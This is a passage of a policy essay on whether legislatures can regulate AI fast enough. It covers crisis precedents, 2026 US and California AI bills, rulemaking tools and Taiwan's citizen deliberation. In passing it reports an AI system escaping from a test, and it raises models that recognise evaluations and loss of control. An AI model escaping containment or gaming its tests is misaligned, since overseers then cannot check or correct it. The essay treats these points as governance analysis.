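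A crisis might break this deadlock by shortening deadlines, weakening vetoes and making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. But the opportunity would be brief, and governments that had not prepared would have to improvise. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, set up emergency contacts, and give public AI institutes a formal role in a crisis.

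The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the best example for those who expect a crisis to bring a fast response. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and by April 2009 the G20 governments had created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the world's financial system. Although this response was comparatively successful, the main US reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, did not become law until July 2010, 22 months after the collapse, and regulators then had to write the detailed rules.

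The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to a more limited response. Within a day, malicious software had locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain afterwards centralised its handling of cyber emergencies, but the attack led to very little new international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with authority over the problem.

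They chose their cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so the cases cannot show how often crises lead to reform. One of their examples also suggests that a crisis is not always necessary. US officials had a full draft of an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments agreed to phase them down in 2016. The draft became useful once the politics changed, which did not require a sudden disaster.

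### Chernobyl, 11 September and the pandemic

Preparation worked well in the response to Chernobyl. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to report a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours, and the other organises emergency help. The reporting convention took effect a month later.

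Negotiators could work so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, in 1984 and 1985. The result was useful but narrow. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the power stations themselves until 1994. That convention required them to agree on how to run a reactor safely, which is much harder than agreeing to report an accident.

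The USA PATRIOT Act became law even faster, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Senate passed it 98 to 1. Parts of it were sensible, such as letting intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information more easily. But from 2006 a court that meets in secret relied on one section to let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

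This law complicates Chatham House's advice. The Justice Department had wanted several of the new surveillance powers before the attacks, and Congress had refused them. Having a proposal ready helps it pass in a crisis, whether or not it is good, and the groups with the most proposals ready may simply be those with the most staff, likely including AI companies and security agencies.

Governments received repeated warnings about pandemics before 2020. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led them to revise the International Health Regulations, which since 2007 have required countries to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. Most countries missed the 2012 deadline for meeting this requirement. In 2011 a review of the swine flu response concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization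 (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

COVID-19 appeared within months. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. They see the pandemic as a warning that even a huge global crisis can fail to produce cooperation. Governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines, many people distrusted experts, and the WHO could not enforce its rules. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency. They left the most disputed part, on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

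Vaccine development was much faster. US regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and the mRNA method. The response to the same crisis was therefore fast where the groundwork existed, but slow where governments still had to agree on their obligations to each other.

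### What Congress did after the Hugging Face breach

None of the AI incidents of 2026 came close to these disasters. In April Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. On 4 June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft AI law that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

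The Hugging Face breach in July had more of the features of a focusing event. It was sudden, it had a victim, and lawmakers and the public learned of it at the same time. Two House bills appeared on 23 July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents one of them, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, as a reaction to the breach. The other was the FRONTIER Act, a part of the June draft that Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced separately. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

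The June draft saved its sponsors time when the breach became news, but it did not guarantee that their proposal fitted the crisis. They had written it before an AI system escaped from a test. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still trying to add provisions on containing models in August.

Time was also short. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that on 21 July the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year, and most members were about to campaign in the midterm elections. Broad support in one chamber is not enough either. A 2024 package on children's online safety passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 but failed to pass the House, Duball notes.

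In early September the Senate responded more to one person's warning than it had to the breach. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that his resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, began negotiating a safety bill. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach, and that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the September recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

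By 16 September the window for action before the elections was already "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy planned to request unanimous consent that day for a kill switch under the companies' own control, but any one of the 100 senators can block such a request. Kennedy himself thought an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the weeks after them. The next day Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. By 29 September the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

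On the same day, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors to check them, and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The accord would fail Liu's test for a substantive response because it changes no enforceable obligation.

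By early September, California Governor Newsom had signed one bill on independent assessment of frontier models and another on a register of AI auditors. But the first sets a date of January 2028 and the second a date of January 2029, so nobody will be able to judge their effect for well over a year.

Technology outages then hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency between 11 and 17 November, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the government and the companies had no evidence that a cyberattack was responsible or that the failures were connected. But the director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to repair software flaws, many of which AI had found. Outages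 linked to AI this indirectly make poor focusing events, because people first have to agree that AI was involved.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a broad AI safety law on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The last of the outages was only two days earlier, so the outages are unlikely to have prompted the outline.

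| Measure | Date | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | 23 July | Not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | 23 July | Not enacted |
| California's two laws on assessment and auditors | By early September | Enacted, with dates in 2028 and 2029 |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's negotiations | September | No law; talks stalled by 29 September |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | September | Not enacted |
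| White House accord | 29 September | Signed, voluntary |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer's proposal | 19 November | Published as an outline |

### Stasis or the start of a punctuation

Federal AI legislation has so far stalled. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (December 2026) describes bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches as still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

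Attention, however, jumped in September. Some of the jump may be the kind of imitation that Walgrave and Vliegenthart described, since a resignation gives legislators little information about AI that they could not have found in August. A surge of attention often comes before a punctuation, but it can also fade without one.

The executive branch was faster because it could use existing powers, as it did with the June export controls on Anthropic's models. The EU was also faster in banning nudification apps. Its legislators had a recognised problem, a bill already in progress and almost no opposition, close to Kingdon's description of an open policy window. Congress had a problem and several proposals but no agreement on which to choose, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Trump as still opposed to regulation. The accord may even have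 helped close the window by letting politicians feel they had responded.

It is too soon to conclude that the breach changed nothing. Less than five months have passed since July, and a response that took as long as the Dodd-Frank Act would arrive in May 2028. Some of the conditions for a response have also improved. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. Before the midterms, House Democrats were preparing a special AI committee with the power to demand documents and testimony, in case they won the chamber. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A floor vote on AI legislation in the House or Senate in the first half of 2027 would be the earliest good sign of a punctuation, meaning a burst of rapid policy change.

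Even then, the response might be late. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about six times in 22 months. A law passed in response to the Hugging Face breach would then apply to systems very different from the ones that caused it.

### Catastrophes that leave no window

All of these examples depend on somebody being left to learn from the crisis. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The same problem arises if people lose control of AI systems and cannot regain it. Legislators might then survive and be determined to act, but be unable to enforce anything.

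Smaller accidents may come first and serve as warnings, and a near miss can create an opportunity for agreement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did not lead to nuclear war, but it frightened the American and Soviet governments enough to agree on a direct line between their capitals in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August.

How much comfort this gives depends on how many warnings governments need. Let *q* be the chance that a serious AI accident is irreversible, and suppose that governments act only after *n* accidents that are not. The chance that the irreversible one comes before they act is

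1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 10%, governments that act after a single warning run a 10% risk, those that wait for three run a 27% risk, and those that wait for five run a 41% risk. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that *q* stays the same. If later accidents involve more capable systems and are harder to recover from, the risk of waiting is higher than these figures. The formula also leaves out accidents that happen while governments are putting their response in place.

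A near miss must also become known before it can prompt a response. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The public did not hear of the incident until the 1990s, so it created no opportunity for policy change at the time. Legislators could be equally unaware if a developer stopped an AI system from escaping and kept quiet about it.

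Chatham House's advice to prepare for a crisis is sound for crises that a society can recover from. Safeguards against irreversible ones have to be in place beforehand, so their advocates need opportunities that don't depend on a crisis, such as an election or a bill that legislators already have to pass.

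## Ways to make rules respond faster

Legislators can put safeguards in place before a crisis only if the rules will still work for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that faster procedures will not close the gap. Lawyers and policy analysts have proposed several such procedures, and governments have tried most of them in other fields. These procedures usually save time at one stage of the response by moving the work to another.

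### Delegation

A legislature can write a goal into law and let an agency fill in the details. This mainly shortens the revision stage, because the agency can change a number or a definition without a new law. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can change that threshold itself. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend to six months.

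In the United States, the Supreme Court has made delegation riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, ending forty years of accepting an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Kornbluh writes that the Court has since allowed the President to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

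If Congress told an agency to regulate "dangerous AI models" without defining them, a company could now try to persuade a judge that Congress meant only a few models. Congress can avoid much of this problem by stating in the law that the agency may define the term, since *Loper Bright* still requires courts to respect an explicit grant of power. But the President could appoint an agency head who declines to use that power.

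Legislators are sometimes reluctant to delegate. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer", according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Under the final law, a state department can only recommend such changes, and the legislature must make them. Delegation also saves little time if the agency is slow, and the federal rules that GAO studied took four years on average.

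### Deadlines with automatic defaults

Congress can set deadlines to make agencies carry out decisions faster. A deadline moves a rule up an agency's list of priorities, as the online legal textbook Open Casebook explains. But agencies miss most of their deadlines, and Washington Monthly reports that they face few consequences as long as they can show they are working on the rule.

Hazardous waste is the best-known case in which Congress added a consequence for missing a deadline. A 1976 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write the main rules, and the agency took about three and a half years. In November 1984 Congress amended the law to add what lawyers call a "hammer", a provision that strict rules would apply automatically if the EPA was late again.

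The amendments divided wastes into groups and gave the EPA between 24 and 66 months, depending on the group, to set treatment standards. If the EPA met the deadline for a waste, companies could keep burying it once they had treated it to the standard. If the EPA missed the deadline, the law would in most cases ban them from burying that waste at all. The threat of a ban gave waste companies a reason to want the agency to finish, whereas under an ordinary deadline they may gain from delay.

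The EPA issued its first standards, for solvents and dioxins, in November 1986, just in time. It finished the last group in May 1990, the month they were due, and published them on 1 June, according to the law article *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. This was a great improvement on the 1970s, but the hammer may not be the only reason, because the agency's leadership had also changed in 1983.

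The speed caused problems. *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources*, an article in a chemical engineering magazine, describes the strain of changing how the country disposed of most of its 250 million tonnes of hazardous waste a year. The EPA had to postpone some bans because there were too few treatment plants, and in 1992 a federal court struck down part of the last group of standards. Congress also had to write much of the detail itself. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* describes many passages as reading more like an agency's regulations than a statute.

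Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that defaults are now also useful because they give companies less reason to challenge new rules in court. Companies often sue to stop a new rule, and if they win, there is usually no rule at all. If the law includes a hammer, a company that gets the agency's rule struck down could face the default instead. Lipton names AI among the subjects on which Congress should consider using hammers.

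Other legal scholars prefer gentler methods. Sylvester (2024) wants courts to order agencies to act whenever they miss an ordinary deadline, as one federal appeals court already does. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, proposes rewarding agencies that finish on time.

A default for AI would be harder to write than a ban on burying waste. The waste ban was as sensible in 1990 as in 1984, but a ban on releasing models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would cover more models every year. Legislators can also back down. The EU's high-risk duties resembled such a default, since they were due to apply whether or not the technical standards were ready, but the EU postponed them.

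Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), relies only on a deadline. It would give NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would resemble the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would roughly triple in those six months.

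The framework has no provision for a missed deadline. Kornbluh wants any law that creates an AI agency to include defaults like those for hazardous waste. Congress could, for instance, place every frontier model in the highest hazard level until the agencies publish the other levels. Developers would then have a strong reason to help the agencies finish.

### Rules triggered by test results

Governments and companies can also agree in advance on what they will do if a test finds a dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called these promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help. This shortens the agenda and decision stages, because people settle the argument before the test result arrives.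 It may also make agreement easier, since someone who doubts that the danger will ever appear can accept a rule that imposes little burden until the danger appears.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached its threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, a faster response than any legislature could have made.

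The developers have also loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. These few cases suggest that companies keep such commitments unless doing so would mean falling behind.

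A law that applied the same trigger to every developer would reduce this pressure, at least within one country. SB 53 goes part of the way by making large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and fining them up to $1 million if they break it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government power to check them. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

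Xavier suggests that governments adopt triggers for the AI systems they use themselves. A pattern of incidents, for example, would automatically lead to an independent review or to suspension. He has not tested the idea.

### A dangerous capability on day 0

Suppose a developer's tests show on day 0 that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks without human help. The table compares a country that has no law on the subject with one that has already agreed on a trigger.

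| Step | Ordinary statute | Pre-agreed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer informs the government | Day 15 | Day 1 |
| Temporary ban on release begins | None | Day 1 |
| Independent testers repeat the test | Not required | Day 14 |
| Government confirms or lifts the ban | Does not apply | Day 30 |
| Legislature passes a law | About day 560 | Before day 0 |
| Agency finishes the detailed rules | About day 930 | Before day 0 |
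| Required safeguards are in place | About day 1,110 | Day 90 |

The reporting times in the example come from SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly. The example applies these deadlines to a test result instead. In the example, the ordinary statute takes 18 months, which is the EU average. Its detailed rules take a year, as the quickest in GAO's study did, and companies then get six months to comply. The other times for the trigger are invented.

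Without a trigger, the developer could legally release the model at any time in the first three years. The length of tasks AI can complete would double about ten times in that period at METR's latest rate, so the safeguards might no longer suit the models in use.

The trigger moves the two and a half years of legislative work to before day 0, so the next dangerous model needs no new law. However, legislators have to guess which capabilities will matter. If a model is dangerous in a way the law doesn't list, the timeline in the first column applies unless somebody holds a general emergency power. A ban on release also has no effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

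False alarms would be common too. Suppose developers test 100 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the alarms are false. If an independent team repeats the test on the flagged models with the same error rates, about 1.6 dangerous models and 0.25 safe ones will fail both times, which cuts the share of false alarms to 13%. But about once every five or six years, the second test will wrongly clear a dangerous model that the first test flagged. The calculation assumes the teams make unrelated mistakes, which would not be true if the model recognised both tests.

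Developers would also have a reason not to test for a capability that would stop a release. A trigger therefore needs a legal duty to run the test, or testers the developer does not control.

### Sandboxes and sunset clauses

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products, often with some rules relaxed, and lets the regulator notice problems and revise its rules before the products spread. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. Economists later found that companies admitted to it raised about 15% more capital over the following two years. This is good evidence that sandboxes help companies, but not that they help regulators write rules faster or better.

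The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, and the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from China's cybersecurity standards committee, National Technical Committee 260, also includes them. Sandboxes suit a hiring tool, which a few employers can try while officials check who gets interviews. They are less useful for the gravest risks of frontier AI. A small trial with cooperative customers would reveal little about what criminals might do with a model, and if a model escaped during the trial, it would be too late to prevent the problem.

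A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it, which forces the subject back onto the agenda. In *We need to address the 'pacing problem'*, Frazier argues that Congress would be more willing to test new ideas if the laws had an expiry date. A temporary AI law might pass in months because its opponents would get another chance to defeat it.

Experience with sunset clauses is mixed. The section of the USA PATRIOT Act behind the bulk collection of phone records was due to expire in 2005, but Congress renewed it several times. The deadline eventually led to reform nearly ten years after the original date, when the section lapsed on 1 June 2015 and, the next day, Congress passed a law ending bulk collection.

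A law normally stays in force when legislators are deadlocked, but a law with a sunset clause also needs their agreement to continue. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because Congress didn't renew it. A requirement to report AI incidents could lapse in the same way if the two parties disagreed about something else in the same bill. One remedy is to make only the most burdensome duties expire.

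### Soft law

Soft law consists of standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but that a government cannot enforce directly. It shortens the decision stage because it doesn't need a majority in a legislature. Few legislatures could revise an AI law every year, but the committee behind China's soft-law framework published the first version in 2024, the second in 2025 and the third, with an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, in September 2026.

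The main weakness of soft law is enforcement. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant built a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI published worldwide by the end of 2019. More than 90% dated from the last three years of that period, which shows how quickly people can write such documents. But only about 30% publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

This figure needs some care because a programme may have an enforcement method it does not publicise, or may mention one it never uses. The database also counts a company's one-page list of principles and a detailed technical standard as one programme each. It ends in 2019, so it leaves out nearly all the pledges on frontier AI.

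Governments can make soft law more effective by linking it to a binding rule. Under the EU's AI Act, independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models with the help of about a thousand participants. They took about nine months and finished in July 2025, whereas an international technical standard usually takes three years. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a simple way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the law.

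Without such a link, soft law depends on companies keeping their word. Kornbluh points out that the industry has repeatedly promised to police itself, from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to the White House accord of September 2026. She argues that the results have been poor, and one of her examples is a chatbot that described to a biosecurity expert how to release a superbug.

### Licensed private auditors

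Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

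Using private auditors could shorten the time it takes both to notice a problem and to revise the rules. An auditor who learns that models have started to recognise a standard test can switch to a different one the next day, without waiting for an agency to change a rule. Private firms can also pay salaries that public AI bodies struggle to match.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient auditor. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to risky investments whose sellers were paying them. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat found a partial solution. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported false readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of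 their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Pollution is much easier to recheck than AI safety because a second person can measure emissions from the same chimney. The original proposal would also require the government to judge auditors by results, but there may be none for very rare disasters, so an auditor who missed a one-in-a-thousand risk would usually look as good as one who found it.

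California has taken up part of the idea. SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires the state to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. The state has until January 2028 to do this, 16 months after the legislature passed the bill. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by the same length of time. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) shows why independence will be difficult. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, and worked with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

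Governor Newsom ordered further advice in September, and a state agency delivered its report about two months later, with Hadfield among its four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. These recommendations have no legal force yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

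Kelly's framework would instead place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They would check safeguards while the models are being built. The examiners would not depend on the companies for fees, but the government would have to recruit them, and the EU's AI Office has struggled to fill even funded posts.

### Who gains power when rules are fast

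Critics often say that all these methods take decisions away from elected legislators. Delegation and emergency powers strengthen the executive, hazard levels give technical experts a say in how much risk the public should bear, and codes and private audits can let companies influence their own supervision. Slow procedures protect people partly by giving them a chance to object.

The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models shows that the concern is realistic, since legislators cannot correct a rule they have not read. Officials finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to see it.

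One check on fast decisions is to let the legislature cancel them afterwards. The European Parliament can do this with the Commission's changes to the AI Act. The US Congress has a weaker power, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress can pass a resolution to overturn a new rule, but the president can veto the resolution, and will often want to if his own agency wrote the rule. A time limit is a stronger check, because if an emergency order expires after 30 days, somebody has to defend it in public to renew it.

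Other safeguards limit what the fast decision-maker may do. Kelly's examiners would deal only with national security and could not interfere with a company's content moderation or business decisions. Kornbluh would have Congress write the companies' main duties into the statute, so that an agency could not quietly drop them, and give the agency its own source of funding. This protects against an unwilling executive, but detailed statutes are harder to revise, so the rules would change somewhat more slowly. Automatic defaults reduce this delay because the agency can still replace them with something better.

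Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, as US environmental laws allow citizens to do. This adds no delay before the government acts, and it works even if the agency has stopped enforcing the rules. But citizens can sue only if they find out that somebody broke a rule, and most of the evidence would be inside the companies.

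## Ways to carry more information into decisions

A fast procedure produces a good rule only if the people using it know enough about the problem. Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that too little information reaches them, and part of premise 4 is that better tools will not change this. Some reformers hope to get more information to decision-makers by letting thousands of citizens deliberate at once. Others want officials to use AI systems to read, summarise and even negotiate on their behalf.

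### How Polis finds agreement

Taiwan has used online deliberation in national lawmaking for longer than most countries. Its vTaiwan process brings citizens, experts and officials together to work out rules for digital technology. Its best-known tool is Polis, a free program that collects short opinions and looks for agreement among them:

1. The organisers write a few statements to start the conversation.
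2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's.
3. The software stores the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together.
4. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
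5. It looks for statements that all the groups support.

For the last step, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together:

consensus score = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ

where *P*₁ is the share in the first group and *k* is the number of groups. Suppose that 200 people oppose the taxi firm Uber and 100 support it:

| Statement | Opponents who agree | Supporters who agree | Everyone | Consensus score |
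|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber must follow every taxi rule | 98% | 30% | 75% | 0.29 |
| Every driver must insure passengers | 70% | 75% | 72% | 0.53 |

The first statement would win a simple vote, but the second has the higher consensus score. A large group cannot outvote a small one under this formula, so people who want a high score have to write something the other side can accept.

vTaiwan's first test, in August 2015, was about Uber. More than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*. They soon formed a group in favour of Uber and another, about twice as large, against it. As each group tried to attract more support, its members began to write about concerns that everyone shared, such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements ended up with almost universal approval, MIT Technology Review reports.

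After the online vote, according to Hung (2020), vTaiwan invites academics, ministry officials and the most active participants to a live-streamed public meeting to turn the results into concrete proposals. Officials draft a bill from these proposals. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that passengers could book through an app.

### What the software and the organisers decide

The groups in a Polis report depend partly on choices that participants never see. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each (*It Takes Three to Converse*, 2026). The software cannot normally report fewer than two groups, so even a public that largely agreed would appear divided. Three quarters of the reports showed exactly two. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where this was possible, usually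 upwards. The new numbers are not necessarily better, but a minister who reads that the public has "two camps" should know that another calculation might find more.

Participants also see only part of the conversation. The median conversation had 128 statements, and people typically voted on about 33 of them. In the Uber case, Polis gave every statement the same chance of being shown, but since 2018 it has been designed to show some more often than others. If ten people have voted on each of two otherwise similar statements, one that all ten supported gets 121 times the weight of one that all ten rejected when Polis chooses which to show. Popular statements therefore collect more votes, and an unpopular one may never reach the people who would have agreed with it.

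*Sorting a Public?*, a study of the Uber conversation, compared the two groups with the statements people wrote. It found that the grouping also lost information, because many opinions were more nuanced than a position for or against Uber. A later vTaiwan conversation about AI regulation produced five groups, the most that the software allows, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

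Anyone can join most vTaiwan conversations, but participants tend to care about the subject already. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, vTaiwan's recruitment probably misses people with less money or education. This matters for AI because workers whose jobs it might change may be less likely than programmers to hear about a consultation.

### Taiwan's 2024 assembly and fraudulent advertising

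Random invitations can reduce this problem. In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, held an online assembly on how to keep AI from filling the internet with deceptive content. The ministry texted 200,000 people and selected participants from the volunteers to resemble the population. About 450 people took part on 23 March, in groups of ten, with an automated facilitator from Stanford University. Without the automated facilitator, the ministry would have needed about 45 trained moderators at once.

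Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April. According to the transcript, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, participants wanted large platforms to identify deceptive AI content and to verify what was genuine, for example with digital signatures. They also wanted the platforms to suspend users who kept posting deceptive material. A law followed quickly:

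| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Citizens deliberate |
| 17 April | Ministry discusses the results with AI companies |
| 9 May | Cabinet approves a package of anti-fraud bills |
| 31 July | Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act takes effect |
| 30 November | Detailed rules for online advertising take effect |

Large platforms must now check who their advertisers are, publish reports on fraud prevention, and act within 24 hours when the authorities tell them an advertisement is fraudulent, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). After the assembly, the Act took only about four months and the detailed rules about eight, which is close to the EU's pace on nudification apps.

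It is harder to say what the assembly contributed. In *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs promised only to treat the results as "important references" for its policies. The Ministry of the Interior was responsible for the draft Act, and AmCham Taiwan complained in its *2024 digital economy position paper* (2024) that the draft lacked consensus among those affected and that the digital ministry had been left out of some discussions. AmCham represents businesses that the rules would burden, so it had reason to object. Still, its complaint makes it unlikely that the Act simply carried out what the citizens had agreed. The assembly may have shown politicians that strict rules would be popular, which would have made a bill already under way easier to pass.

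The participants were also less representative of the public than the people who were randomly sent the messages. Tang said that 120 of them, more than a quarter, were practitioners, and people who answer a government text message about AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who delete it.

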